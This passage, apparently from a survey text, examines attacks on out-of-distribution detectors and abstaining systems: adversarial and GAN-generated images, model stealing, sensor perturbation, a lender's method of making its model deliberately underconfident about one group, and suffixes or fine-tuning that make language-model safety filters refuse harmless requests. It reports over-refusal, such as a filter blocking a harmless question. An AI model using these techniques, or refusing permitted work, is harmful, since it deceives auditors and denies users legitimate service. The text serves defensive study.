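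In the first of two further tests outside the benchmark setting, Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service from Clarifai, which sorts images into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". They could only send images and read the confidences. They started from 30 harmless images (digits, items of clothing and noise), all of which the service had rated safe, and produced versions of every image that it put in each of the four other classes. This took about 3,000 queries on average, and the mean confidence in the wrong class was 0.7.

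The purpose of getting a picture of a digit labelled "explicit" was to waste the time of human moderators, who would have to review a flood of such images from fake accounts. The attack uses wrong answers to reduce availability. Thirty images are a small sample, and a service could notice or charge for thousands of near-identical queries. Still, moderation tools make this kind of error without an attacker. According to a press report that Sehwag and colleagues cite, software that London's Metropolitan Police used to look for nudity kept flagging desert landscapes.

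In one test, researchers printed logos and invented signs that weren't traffic signs and showed them to a sign-recognition network that had classified 98.5% of its test images correctly. They had optimised the designs under random changes of lighting, angle and size so that the effect would survive a real camera. The researchers could change the interior of the invented signs without limit, and the network classified these signs as the chosen traffic sign in 95.2% of cases. The test covered only recognition, and a car that also checks a map might not act on the result.

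### Attacking the detector and the classifier together

A detector that doesn't depend on confidence calls for a different attack, since raising the confidence may leave the detector's score high. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, put both aims into one objective:

$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8}\ \lambda\, s(x+\delta) + \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, T\big) .
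$$

Here $x$ is an OOD image, $s$ is the detector's score, $T$ is the class the attacker wants, and $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the confidence in $T$ rises. The attacker adjusts the pixels in 100 to 1,000 small steps, cutting back any change that exceeds the budget. Both terms are usually low by the end.

If the weight $\lambda$ is too small, the image gets the class the attacker wants but the detector flags it. If it is too large, the image passes the detector but gets a different class. Song and colleagues tried several values and reported the best result, which assumes an attacker who knows the whole system.

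The tests covered six detectors. ODIN, Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure all use the classifier's confidence, and the last two also train the classifier to have low confidence on a sample of out-of-distribution images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class. The autoencoder is a separate network that compresses and rebuilds each image, and it flags images that it rebuilds badly. Deep-SVDD encloses the features of ordinary images in a sphere and flags images whose features fall outside it.

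The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, and each detector flagged 5% of ordinary images. The table gives the miss rate in percent, before and after the attack, for 1,000 images from each source.

| Detector | Digits | VOC12 photos | ImageNet photos | Internet photos | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2 → 100 | 17.8 → 100 | 24.7 → 100 | 30.3 → 100 | 13.3 → 99.6 | 12.1 → 73.1 |
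| Network Agnostophobia | 15.6 → 99.5 | 25.3 → 96.3 | 22.2 → 97.1 | 14.0 → 99.4 | 0 → 45.8 | 0 → 35.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 8.9 → 94.1 | 10.8 → 95.4 | 7.3 → 88.7 | 76.5 → 97.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Autoencoder | 0 → 0 | 56.1 → 88.2 | 53.5 → 82.5 | 93.6 → 99.2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Deep-SVDD | 59.8 → 100 | 51.6 → 99.9 | 58.6 → 99.5 | 97.9 → 100 | 18.4 → 99.0 | 0 → 59.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 18.5 → 99.2 | 23.4 → 99.5 | 31.1 → 100 | 24.6 → 99.8 | 0 → 71.2 | 0 → 21.8 |

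No detector caught more than 18% of the altered photographs from any source. Nearly all the photographs that went undetected were assigned the attacker's chosen class. For example, the Mahalanobis detector missed 95.4% of the altered VOC12 photographs, and 93.6% of the altered VOC12 photographs were both missed and assigned the chosen class.

Altered noise often failed to evade detection. The Mahalanobis detector and the autoencoder caught all of it, and Outlier Exposure caught 78% of the uniform noise. This is probably because noise differs from photographs in every pixel, and a change of 8 brightness levels is too small to make up the difference. Altered digits also failed against the autoencoder. Detectors like these can stop an attacker who can send only noise, but an attacker who can choose the starting image will choose a photograph. Noise does sometimes work, though. In the earlier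 experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, ODIN caught nearly all altered noise with one network but missed nearly all of it with another.

Even before the attack, detectors missed most of some kinds of unusual input. The Mahalanobis detector was the best or close to it on most sources, yet it missed 76.5% of a set of ordinary internet photographs that earlier evaluations hadn't used. An attacker who discovered this could send such photographs without having to calculate any changes to them. Outlier Exposure caught all the noise with one classifier, but missed 99.5% of the Gaussian noise when Song and colleagues switched to a classifier of another design.

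They also tried 22 common kinds of image corruption, such as blur and geometric distortion. Blurring or distorting VOC12 and ImageNet photographs raised the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate about fivefold, although one would expect a damaged image to look more unusual. An attacker may therefore be able to get unusual images past the detector more often with only photo-editing software and no access to the model.

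### What adversarial training costs

The standard defence against small perturbations is adversarial training, in which the developer alters training examples to fool the model and teaches it to label them correctly. This works tolerably well for altered versions of ordinary images. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, an attacker could get the model to assign a randomly chosen class to only 22.9% of altered CIFAR-10 images, but succeeded 87.9% of the time when starting from noise.

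The gap was even wider for a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For a network trained on digits, the attack succeeded with 0.6% of altered digits and 72.1% of altered ImageNet photographs. The guarantee covers only small changes to digits, so the result for photographs doesn't contradict it. The attacker's control over the output was limited. When Sehwag and colleagues targeted the class that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network rated least likely, the success rate with noise fell to 7.1%.

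Song and colleagues then put their detectors on top of an adversarially trained classifier and found a trade-off. These are the results in percent for ImageNet photographs and the four detectors that depend on the classifier:

| Detector | Unmodified images missed, normal training | Unmodified images missed, adversarial training | Altered images missed, normal training | Altered images missed, adversarial training | Altered images missed and given the target class, adversarial training |
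|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 | 72.8 | 100 | 49.2 | 20.0 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2 | 58.6 | 97.1 | 57.3 | 39.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 | 46.0 | 88.7 | 47.9 | 41.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1 | 68.6 | 100 | 65.6 | 32.5 |

Adversarial training made the attack much harder, but it also made the detectors much worse at detecting unmodified OOD images. Out of 100 unmodified photographs of this kind, ODIN would miss about 73, compared with 25 before. In plots of the network's internal features, CIFAR-10 images form separate groups after normal training but overlap considerably with OOD images after adversarial training. Features that don't change under small perturbations seem to carry less of the detail that a detector could use to recognise OOD images.

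With adversarial training, ODIN missed fewer altered photographs than unmodified ones (49.2% against 72.8%). The attack was designed to get each photograph assigned to a particular class as well as accepted, and aiming for a class apparently made acceptance less likely. An attacker who only wants an image accepted would do better to leave it unmodified, so ODIN's miss rate against such an attacker is at least 72.8%. The fall from 100% to 49.2% therefore overstates the defence's benefit in that case.

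### Generated images and stronger detectors

All the alterations so far stay within a budget, and a defender might hope to recognise them by the faint pattern they leave in the pixels. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, removed that handle. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a new image $G(z)$. Theirs had learned to draw human faces or cartoon faces. The attack leaves the pixels alone and searches over the list of numbers:

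$$
z' = \underset{z}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, T\big).
$$

The classifier then labels a face as, for example, "airplane". Without a detector, an attacker with full access succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts on both CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. An attacker who saw only the outputs and could send up to 25,000 queries succeeded in 62% to 97% of attempts.

Hu and Pang then added detectors and counted an attack as successful only if the image passed the detector and the network assigned it the chosen class. One detector, ATOM, was trained on altered outliers, so its developers anticipated this kind of manipulation. The ranges below are average success rates in percent over two networks and two kinds of face.

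| Detector | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, queries only | Traffic signs, full access | Traffic signs, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 86–96 | 40–59 | 69–94 | 10–37 |
| Outlier Exposure | 13–56 | 35–75 | 23–73 | 1–7 |
| ATOM | 56–86 | 11–34 | 55–63 | 0.2–3 |

The success rates for attackers with full access are better read as minimums. In the row for Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, attackers who could only send queries often did better than attackers with full access, who could have run the same search. The full-access search must have missed inputs that would have worked. Hu and Pang in effect confirm this with a different search method, which raised the success rate from 27% to 49% against Outlier Exposure and from 86% to 99% against ATOM in one setting.

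The numbers are also coarse, because each class had only 10 test images. The comparison with perturbation attacks is a little unfair too. When attackers could only query the unprotected traffic-sign networks, the GAN attack succeeded in around 90% of attempts and the perturbation attacks in at most 27%, but only the perturbation attacks had to stay within a perturbation budget of 8. The experiments do show that such a budget is a convention among researchers, which an attacker has no reason to follow if no person will inspect the image.

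*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) reached a similar result by searching for the worst cases among several families of generated or transformed outliers. All ten strong detectors it tested lost a notable amount of performance in more than one family. Three of them, including two from Hein and colleagues, had been trained against small pixel changes but were vulnerable to affine transformations, which shift, turn or stretch an image.

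Larger models haven't solved the problem. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked detectors built on a large vision transformer that had first been trained on a much larger collection of images. The detectors had to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which are similar in style but show different objects. Fort measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The best single detector scored 98%, slightly above the human level of about 96%.

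An invisible change of at most one brightness level per pixel lowered that detector's score to 41%, meaning it ranked the altered outliers as more ordinary than in-distribution images. A variant that subtracts a general measure of distance held up better, falling from 97% to 72%. A detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with words, fell from 95% to below 10%. The attack used only 128 images, but effects this large don't require many more images to detect.

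In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked seven existing detectors on CIFAR-10 by altering out-of-distribution images to raise the score that marks an image as ordinary. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 brightness levels, the detectors missed between 62% and 94% of the altered images. When it could change them by up to 8 levels, all seven missed more than 99%. The paper's own detector was more resistant but still missed at least 82% at the 8-level limit.

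Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can compute gradients through the classifier and the detector. Without that access, success rates drop, sometimes to almost nothing, as in the traffic-sign experiment with ATOM. Secrecy and query limits therefore give an operator some real protection, but that protection is weak when the detector is a published method running on a downloadable network. This setup is common, and it is the one these researchers attacked.

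Language models have a related weakness, since a request in an unusual form can fall outside the examples they were trained to refuse.

### Copying a model with unrelated queries

A model's answers to strange inputs can be useful to an attacker even when no person or system acts on them. Suppose a company sells access to a classifier for bird species. Someone sends it photographs of buses, and it returns its usual list of confidences, perhaps 40% gull and 25% heron. These confidences show how the model divides up the input space, even though they are worthless as descriptions of a bus. Anyone who collects enough such answers can use them to train a copy of the model.

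*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) showed that an attacker can copy an image model by querying it with random images from a different source than its training data. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's training data or architecture, and the copy can perform well even with a different architecture. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz made a reasonable copy of one commercial image service's model with about $30 of queries.

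A system that abstains on OOD inputs reveals less to someone trying to copy it. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposes deliberately answering such inputs wrongly, because the copying attacks known at the time all relied on OOD queries. The more unusual the query, the more the answer comes from a second model trained to give wrong answers. This reduced the accuracy of the copies by up to 40%, while accuracy for ordinary users fell by less than half a percentage point.

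The defence fails whenever its detector does. An attacker who can get an altered image past the detector will receive the model's real predictions again, and can use the half-finished copy as a substitute model for preparing the alterations. An attacker who has some real bird photographs doesn't need to alter anything. The defence can also harm honest customers in a way that accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't measure, because a customer with an unusual case gets a deliberately wrong answer and no warning. That would be hard to defend in a medical product, where the system could simply refuse to answer.

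People can now copy a language model without sending it unusual inputs. They collect its answers and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation. Their requests can be the same ones that paying customers send, about code, homework or contracts, so a detector for unusual inputs will catch few of them. The provider has to examine accounts and traffic volumes instead of individual queries.

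## Forcing a classifier or a vehicle to abstain

If a system abstains when it is uncertain, an attacker can stop it from working by making it uncertain. An outsider can put something strange in front of it or perturb an ordinary input until its score crosses the threshold for abstaining. The operator can also change the model so that it is uncertain about people the operator would rather not serve. The access required varies widely. A protester needs a traffic cone, someone who perturbs sensor readings needs a way into the sensors and usually some knowledge of the model, and the operator already controls the system.

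### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel invited people in San Francisco to immobilise Cruise and Waymo driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group announced a "Week of Cone" shortly before the California Public Utilities Commission was due to vote on letting both companies expand. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) describes two masked people putting a cone on an empty car in a busy street. The car stayed where it was with its side lights flashing orange, and the activists expected it to remain there until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times over a few months.

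Neither company told KQED why a cone has this effect. Waymo told The Drive, in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, that the group misunderstood how the cars work. The cone might block a sensor, register as an obstacle directly ahead, or break a rule against driving with something on the car, and none of these requires an outlier score. The protests therefore show that a strange object can trigger a vehicle's fallback, but not that an OOD detector flagged it. Stopping may have been the right response, since a car shouldn't drive at speed with a loose object on its bonnet, but the car had no way to remove the cone.

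Ziwen Wan, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that developers make driving software as conservative as possible because safety violations are so serious. The software may then fail to drive normally even when it is safe. Wan had studied open-source data, so this explanation is plausible for the Cruise and Waymo cars but is not a finding about them.

Cones can also stop a car without being unusual. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has been pulling up in front of Waymo cars and setting out cones around them. The cars treat the cones as marking a no-go zone, which is what cones on a road normally mean. A better OOD detector wouldn't help, because the car reads the scene correctly and the problem is that the cones were placed by someone who shouldn't have put them there.

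The San Francisco protests were a slow way to disrupt a taxi service, because each cone stopped only one car. KQED put Cruise's fleet at 300 cars at night and Waymo's at about 100. Cruise told Taylor that the effect on its fleet was small, and the commission later voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

### The San Francisco power cut

A far larger stoppage happened by accident. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they have made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked and staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion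 on already jammed streets, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

The SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, Waymo's data for the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages, and just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., which is about two stops per car. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. The SFCTA also lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. A Waymo representative had earlier spoken of a "small number of instances" of this kind, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

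Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic signals, and they did so with few problems early in the blackout. They stopped because of an extra layer of caution, which Waymo says it introduced during its early deployment and had found effective in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software.

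That seems right, although the software and the staffing depended on each other. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Spread evenly over eleven hours, 1,593 stoppages would give each assistant about two an hour, which seems manageable even if each took several minutes. But the requests were concentrated in the evening, there may have been many more requests than stoppages, and some of the 70 assistants were probably off shift. A team sized for isolated stoppages will be too small when a single cause affects hundreds of cars at once.

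By March 2026, Waymo could notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals no longer had to contact remote staff, as Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This addresses the cause, because a car that has been notified of the outage can interpret a dark signal much more easily. But a message from the company can now make every car drive less cautiously, so Waymo will have to protect that message from forgery.

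Nobody attacked Waymo that day, and an attacker would have to black out a large part of a city to repeat the effect, which is much harder than using a cone. The episode is still the best evidence of what forced abstention could do to a fleet, because a shared cause produced more stops in one day than the cone protesters caused in months.

### Perturbing sensor readings

An attacker who can alter the data a system receives can force it to abstain without using a strange object. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, measured this on a system for industrial maintenance. A neural network reads the last 30 cycles of an engine's sensor data and predicts how many more cycles the engine will last. A language-model agent then decides whether to order maintenance. ConfGuard sits between the network and the agent, and sends the case to a human planner if the prediction looks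 physically implausible.

Its test relies on the fact that engines don't get younger. The remaining life should never rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The monitor takes the last $k$ predictions it accepted for an engine, carries them forward to the present, and gets a lower and an upper value, $A^{\downarrow}$ and $A^{\uparrow}$, for what the network should now predict. If $f(x)$ is the actual prediction, the score is essentially

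$$
s(x) = \max\big(A^{\downarrow} - f(x),\; f(x) - A^{\uparrow},\; 0\big),
$$

with one more term that grows when the prediction's error margin extends below zero. The monitor abstains if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The operator sets the threshold by choosing what share of a healthy data stream may go to a human on average, in this case 5%.

On clean data the monitor did better than this target. With $k=30$ it escalated 2.7% of 10,196 windows of sensor data from simulated aircraft engines. Arunkumar and colleagues then fitted a small perturbation of the sensor readings to push the score as high as possible, and the monitor escalated 96.1% of queries, or 98.8% with $k=5$. The clean rate was 8% in runs that used only data from after an engine had begun to wear out, when predictions are noisier, but this is still far below the rate under attack.

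The attack succeeds so easily because of how the monitor limits other attacks. If a perturbation shifts the prediction by $\Delta$, the monitor abstains exactly when

$$
\Delta > m + \tau,
$$

where $m$ is the room the engine's recent history leaves in that direction. An attacker who wants a wrong maintenance decision has to keep $\Delta$ below this limit, and on clean histories that confined such an attacker to 4.6% of healthy windows. An attacker who only wants to stop the system has to exceed the limit once in each window. In these experiments the attacker could typically lower a prediction by 67 cycles, while the monitor's tolerance for a sudden fall was around 18 cycles in the $k=5$ version.

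An attack can stop the system even if it has a different aim. One perturbation in the study was designed to make healthy engines look worn out. The monitor escalated about 94% of the affected healthy windows, so the attack caused almost no unnecessary maintenance, but the agent couldn't do its job either. A Mahalanobis detector applied to the sensor data abstained on every attacked window. Any monitor that responds to an attack by calling a human will have this weakness to some degree.

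Arunkumar and colleagues put the cost at $43 per decision, assuming that each escalation takes a planner half an hour at $90 an hour. For an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day, an escalation rate of 2.7% means 27 escalations and about 13 hours of work, which two planners can handle. A rate of 96.1% means 480 hours, or 60 people working eight-hour shifts. No maintenance department keeps 60 spare planners, so cases would have to wait, and the $43 doesn't include whatever goes wrong in the meantime.

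The attacker needs write access to the sensor data, and someone with that much access to a factory may have simpler ways to stop it. The engines were also simulated. These limits affect how often anyone will use the attack, but the measured weakness is still real. The attack ran continuously, which may not be necessary. The monitor compares each prediction only with ones it has accepted, so after rejecting a window it has to rely on older predictions. On clean data, one rejection sometimes led to a series of others. It is an open question whether a brief perturbation could cause a long stoppage in this way.

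### When being noticed deters an attacker

ConfGuard has no defence against forced abstention, but Arunkumar and colleagues argue that the operator will notice the attack, so the attacker gives up the secrecy that makes wrong decisions dangerous. They add that the operator knows how often clean engines escalate, so a far higher rate across the fleet is evidence of an attack. They haven't built or tested an alarm based on this rate.

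An operator would certainly notice the share of windows escalated jumping from 2.7% to 96.1%, but a smaller attack is harder to notice. If an attacker blocks nearly all decisions about one engine in a fleet of 100, the share across the fleet rises only to about 3.6%, still below the 5% the operator had agreed to accept. Tracking each engine separately would reveal this attack, since nine out of ten clean engines had at most 7.6% of their windows escalated. But an attacker who wants to block just a few important decisions can keep the engine's rate near 7%, so that it looks like an engine with slightly noisy sensors.

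The abstention rate can also rise without an attack. In a simulation where operating conditions changed after the operator had set the threshold, the rate averaged 6.1% in one run with no attack. In San Francisco, a power cut caused the surge in requests. An alarm based on the abstention rate alerts the operator to a change, but someone still has to find the cause.

Detecting an attack achieves little unless the attacker has something to lose or the operator can quickly switch to another way of working. A spy with hidden access to a plant's sensors would lose that access once engineers investigated, and a rival company would risk prosecution, so the risk of being noticed deters both.

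Attention was a large part of Safe Street Rebel's aim, so a less visible attack would have served the group worse. One organiser told KQED that the group thought of cones on the cars as "a funny image that could captivate people". The members wore masks, stayed anonymous and rode off on electric bikes.

The man in Denver has not made much effort to hide. In *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Stumpf counts around 30 incidents since Waymo started its service there in September 2026, in which he also threw eggs at the cars. The police have traced his car to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. Tangermann reports that the district attorney's office isn't pressing charges, because without damage it doesn't believe he committed a crime. Officials are looking for another legal way to stop him, but for now he has little reason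 to give up the attack, even though it is widely known.

A stoppage can continue after people notice it. San Francisco's emergency managers knew almost immediately on 20 December that Waymo cars were in the way. According to The Voice of San Francisco, they called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

Arunkumar and colleagues also suggest limiting how often each machine can escalate. This would protect the planners' time, but once a machine reaches its limit, the system must either act on a prediction it has flagged as unreliable or do nothing. An attacker could use up a machine's escalations and then choose when to launch a second attack.

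### A lender that makes its model unsure

Forced abstention is likely to go unreported when the system's operator is the attacker, because the people who could report it work for the operator. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that labels applicants it doesn't want as uncertain cases. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender puts them through a convoluted review or demanding requirements until many give up. The paper's experiments used public datasets.

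The attack, called Mirage, starts from an honest model, trained in the usual way and adjusted so that its confidence matches how often it is right. The lender then chooses a region $U$ of the input space. In the experiment on loans, it contained people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The lender trains the model further with a loss that depends on whether an applicant is in the region:

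$$
L(x, y) = \begin{cases} -\log f(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \notin U, \\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,t_\varepsilon\big) & \text{if } x \in U. \end{cases}
$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Outside the region this is the ordinary training loss, which rewards confidence in the correct answer. Inside, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from a target $t_\varepsilon$ that the lender has chosen. With $C$ possible answers, the target is

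$$
t_\varepsilon(\ell) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{for the correct answer,} \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{for every other answer.} \end{cases}
$$

The training target splits probability almost evenly between the possible outcomes, with a small bonus $\varepsilon$ for the correct one. A loan has two outcomes, repayment or default, and the experiment used $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so the model learns to assign 60% to the correct outcome and 40% to the other. It still predicts the correct outcome, but if a lender sends everyone below 65% confidence to manual review, it will send most of this group.

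The bonus hides the attack from anyone who checks only accuracy. Without it ($\varepsilon = 0$), the model gives the two outcomes about equal probability and often picks the wrong one. Its accuracy on the targeted borrowers fell from 93.6% to 51.3%, which an auditor would notice. If the bonus is too large, the lender can't use a confidence threshold to separate the targeted group from other applicants. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the model is about 90% confident in its predictions for the targeted group and similarly confident for many others. Rabanser and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well.

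The attack was tried on several tasks. The table gives percentages, except in the last two columns, which are in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

| Task | Group made uncertain | Share of data | Accuracy on the group | Calibration error | Gap at the targeted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement | 2.2 | 93.6 → 93.7 | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11.4 |
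| Income over $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4 | 76.3 → 76.3 | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9 | 61.7 → 61.8 | 6.7 → 17.3 | 32.9 |
| Type of object in a photograph | Willow trees | 1.0 | 92.0 → 92.2 | 6.6 → 18.2 | 58.5 |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in each task. The model was slightly more accurate on the targeted borrowers than on borrowers in general, so its accuracy did not justify lower confidence in its predictions for them.

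The lender can do this by choosing the loss function, without using an unusual input or tampering with an applicant's data. An outsider who can tamper with the training data might get a similar effect with a backdoor.

### Checking confidence without seeing the model

Mirage lowers a model's confidence without changing its answers, so an auditor should compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 200 predictions, about 120 of them should be correct. If 188 are correct, the model's confidence is far too low for those cases.

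A lender may refuse to show an auditor its model, and if it only reports confidence scores, it can invent them. Rabanser and colleagues' remedy, Confidential Guardian, uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The lender first commits to a model, meaning that it fixes the model in encoded form and can't swap it later in the audit. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes. For each case, the lender proves that the probabilities came from the committed model, then assigns the case to a bin according to its confidence. It keeps encoded running totals for each bin and finally proves that

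$$
\big|\text{accuracy in the bin} - \text{average confidence in the bin}\big| \le \alpha
$$

holds for every bin, where $\alpha$ is a public tolerance. The auditor learns whether the model passed and nothing else about it.

A proof that the lender ran its model correctly wouldn't rule out discrimination, because the false uncertainty is built into the model. Rabanser and colleagues show mathematically that a few groups of extra neurons can detect whether an input lies in a chosen box-shaped region and change the outputs only there.

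Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. The paper mentions 1 to 3 percentage points as a realistic margin for average calibration error. With a 3-point margin, the manipulated loan and income models would pass, with averages of 2.9 and 2.3, while the unmanipulated image models would fail, with 6.6 and 6.7. Testing each bin is better suited to finding a small group, because the gap at the targeted confidence was 11.4 points for loans. Even this gap understates the difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the group, presumably because the bin also contains applicants for whom low confidence is warranted.

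The results for willows probably make detection look easier than it would be against a careful attacker. Changing the model's confidence on 1% of the images can move the average calibration error by at most two percentage points, but the reported rise is more than eleven. The extra training must have changed the model's confidence on many other images, unless the published averages were computed on a different mix of data. An attacker who managed to change the model's confidence only on willows would shift the average much less.

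The audit also depends on the reference data including enough people from the targeted group. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed such people from the data. Some underconfidence remained even after they had removed all of them, apparently because the attack also affects similar inputs just outside the targeted region. The audit can also miss underconfidence when errors in opposite directions cancel. A lender could in principle hide underconfident predictions about one group among overconfident predictions in the same bin, though this would make its model somewhat less accurate. Checking each group separately would prevent this, but the auditor would have to guess which groups to check.

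Proofs for small models require little time and communication. The proof for one loan case takes 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication on a laptop, so a reference set of 9,000 cases takes about an hour. The model that estimates age would need an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph. At that rate, the full set of 4,741 photographs would take 18 days and about six terabytes, so an auditor would have to use fewer photographs or more computers.

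An honest model can fail the audit because it is badly calibrated, and Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate. A lender that passes may still treat applicants unfairly. It could use a different model for real applicants unless each decision comes with its own proof, or it could send a group to manual review under a written rule unrelated to confidence. A regulator can look for both by comparing how often each group ends up in review, which needs no cryptography. The calibration check then helps answer the harder question of whether the model had a good reason to be unsure about the people it referred.

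## Provoking refusals in language models and agents

A language model that refuses a request is abstaining, usually because the request seems dangerous rather than because it is rare. Many developers also add a safety filter, a second model that classifies each request as safe or unsafe and can block even a very common one. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) reports an example that involved no attack. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered a filter for sexually explicit content.

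Missing evidence also leads to refusals. If a model answers from a set of documents and they seem to lack the answer, it may reply that it doesn't know. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention for agents as refusing, asking for clarification or withholding a critical action when the result would be incorrect, harmful or not justified by the evidence.

Refusal does have something like a detector's score inside the network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, computed one from a model's internal activations:

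$$
p(x) = (h_x - \bar{h}_0) \cdot v .
$$

Here $h_x$ is the list of activations for input $x$ at one layer, $\bar{h}_0$ is the average for neutral inputs, and $v$ is the direction that best separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. This score rises when an input resembles training data that developers marked as forbidden, whereas an OOD detector's score rises when an input is unlike the training data. To provoke a refusal, an attacker therefore has to make the input look dangerous or the evidence look inadequate, and can do either in ordinary language.

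Refusals also attract less suspicion than wrong answers. Shafran and colleagues point out that models often decline to answer and that nobody can fact-check a refusal.

### Safety filters and altered prompt templates

Many programs wrap each request to a language model in a prompt template, a fixed text with standing instructions that the program keeps in a file on the user's computer. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, consider an attacker who changes this file, either through a software flaw or by getting users to download a doctored template. Write $m_u$ for the user's request, $m_t$ for the template and $g(m_t)$ for the altered template, and let $f = 1$ mean that the filter blocks the combined text. For every harmless request, the attacker wants

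$$
f(m_u \oplus m_t) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(m_u \oplus g(m_t)) = 1 ,
$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts. The filter's false alarm rate then approaches 100% for one victim and stays the same for everybody else.

Zhang and colleagues started with an openly harmful sentence that the filter would block. A search program then replaced and deleted parts of it, favouring versions that were shorter and further from the original meaning but still triggered the filter. This produced a fragment that means little to a human reader.

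An attacker with full access to Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, could make it block 98.8% of harmless requests, including maths problems, programming tasks and general questions, by adding about 40 characters to the end. Barring the search from using toxic words only lowered this to 97.6%. Newer versions of the filter did worse. Averaged over the study's seven settings, the attack made the first Llama Guard block 75.5% of requests, the second 89.5% and the third 93.2%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers pay too little attention to false alarms caused on purpose.

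The attack was much weaker against GPT-4o, a large commercial model. An attacker who could only send queries made it refuse at most 15.5% of requests, and text prepared on Llama Guard 3 worked on it only 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning protects GPT-4o is doubtful, because OpenAI didn't build the model to reason at length before answering and because the comparison is between a dedicated filter and a general chatbot.

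An attacker who can add to a model's training data doesn't need the template. After further training on ten examples of harmless requests being refused, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2.3%.

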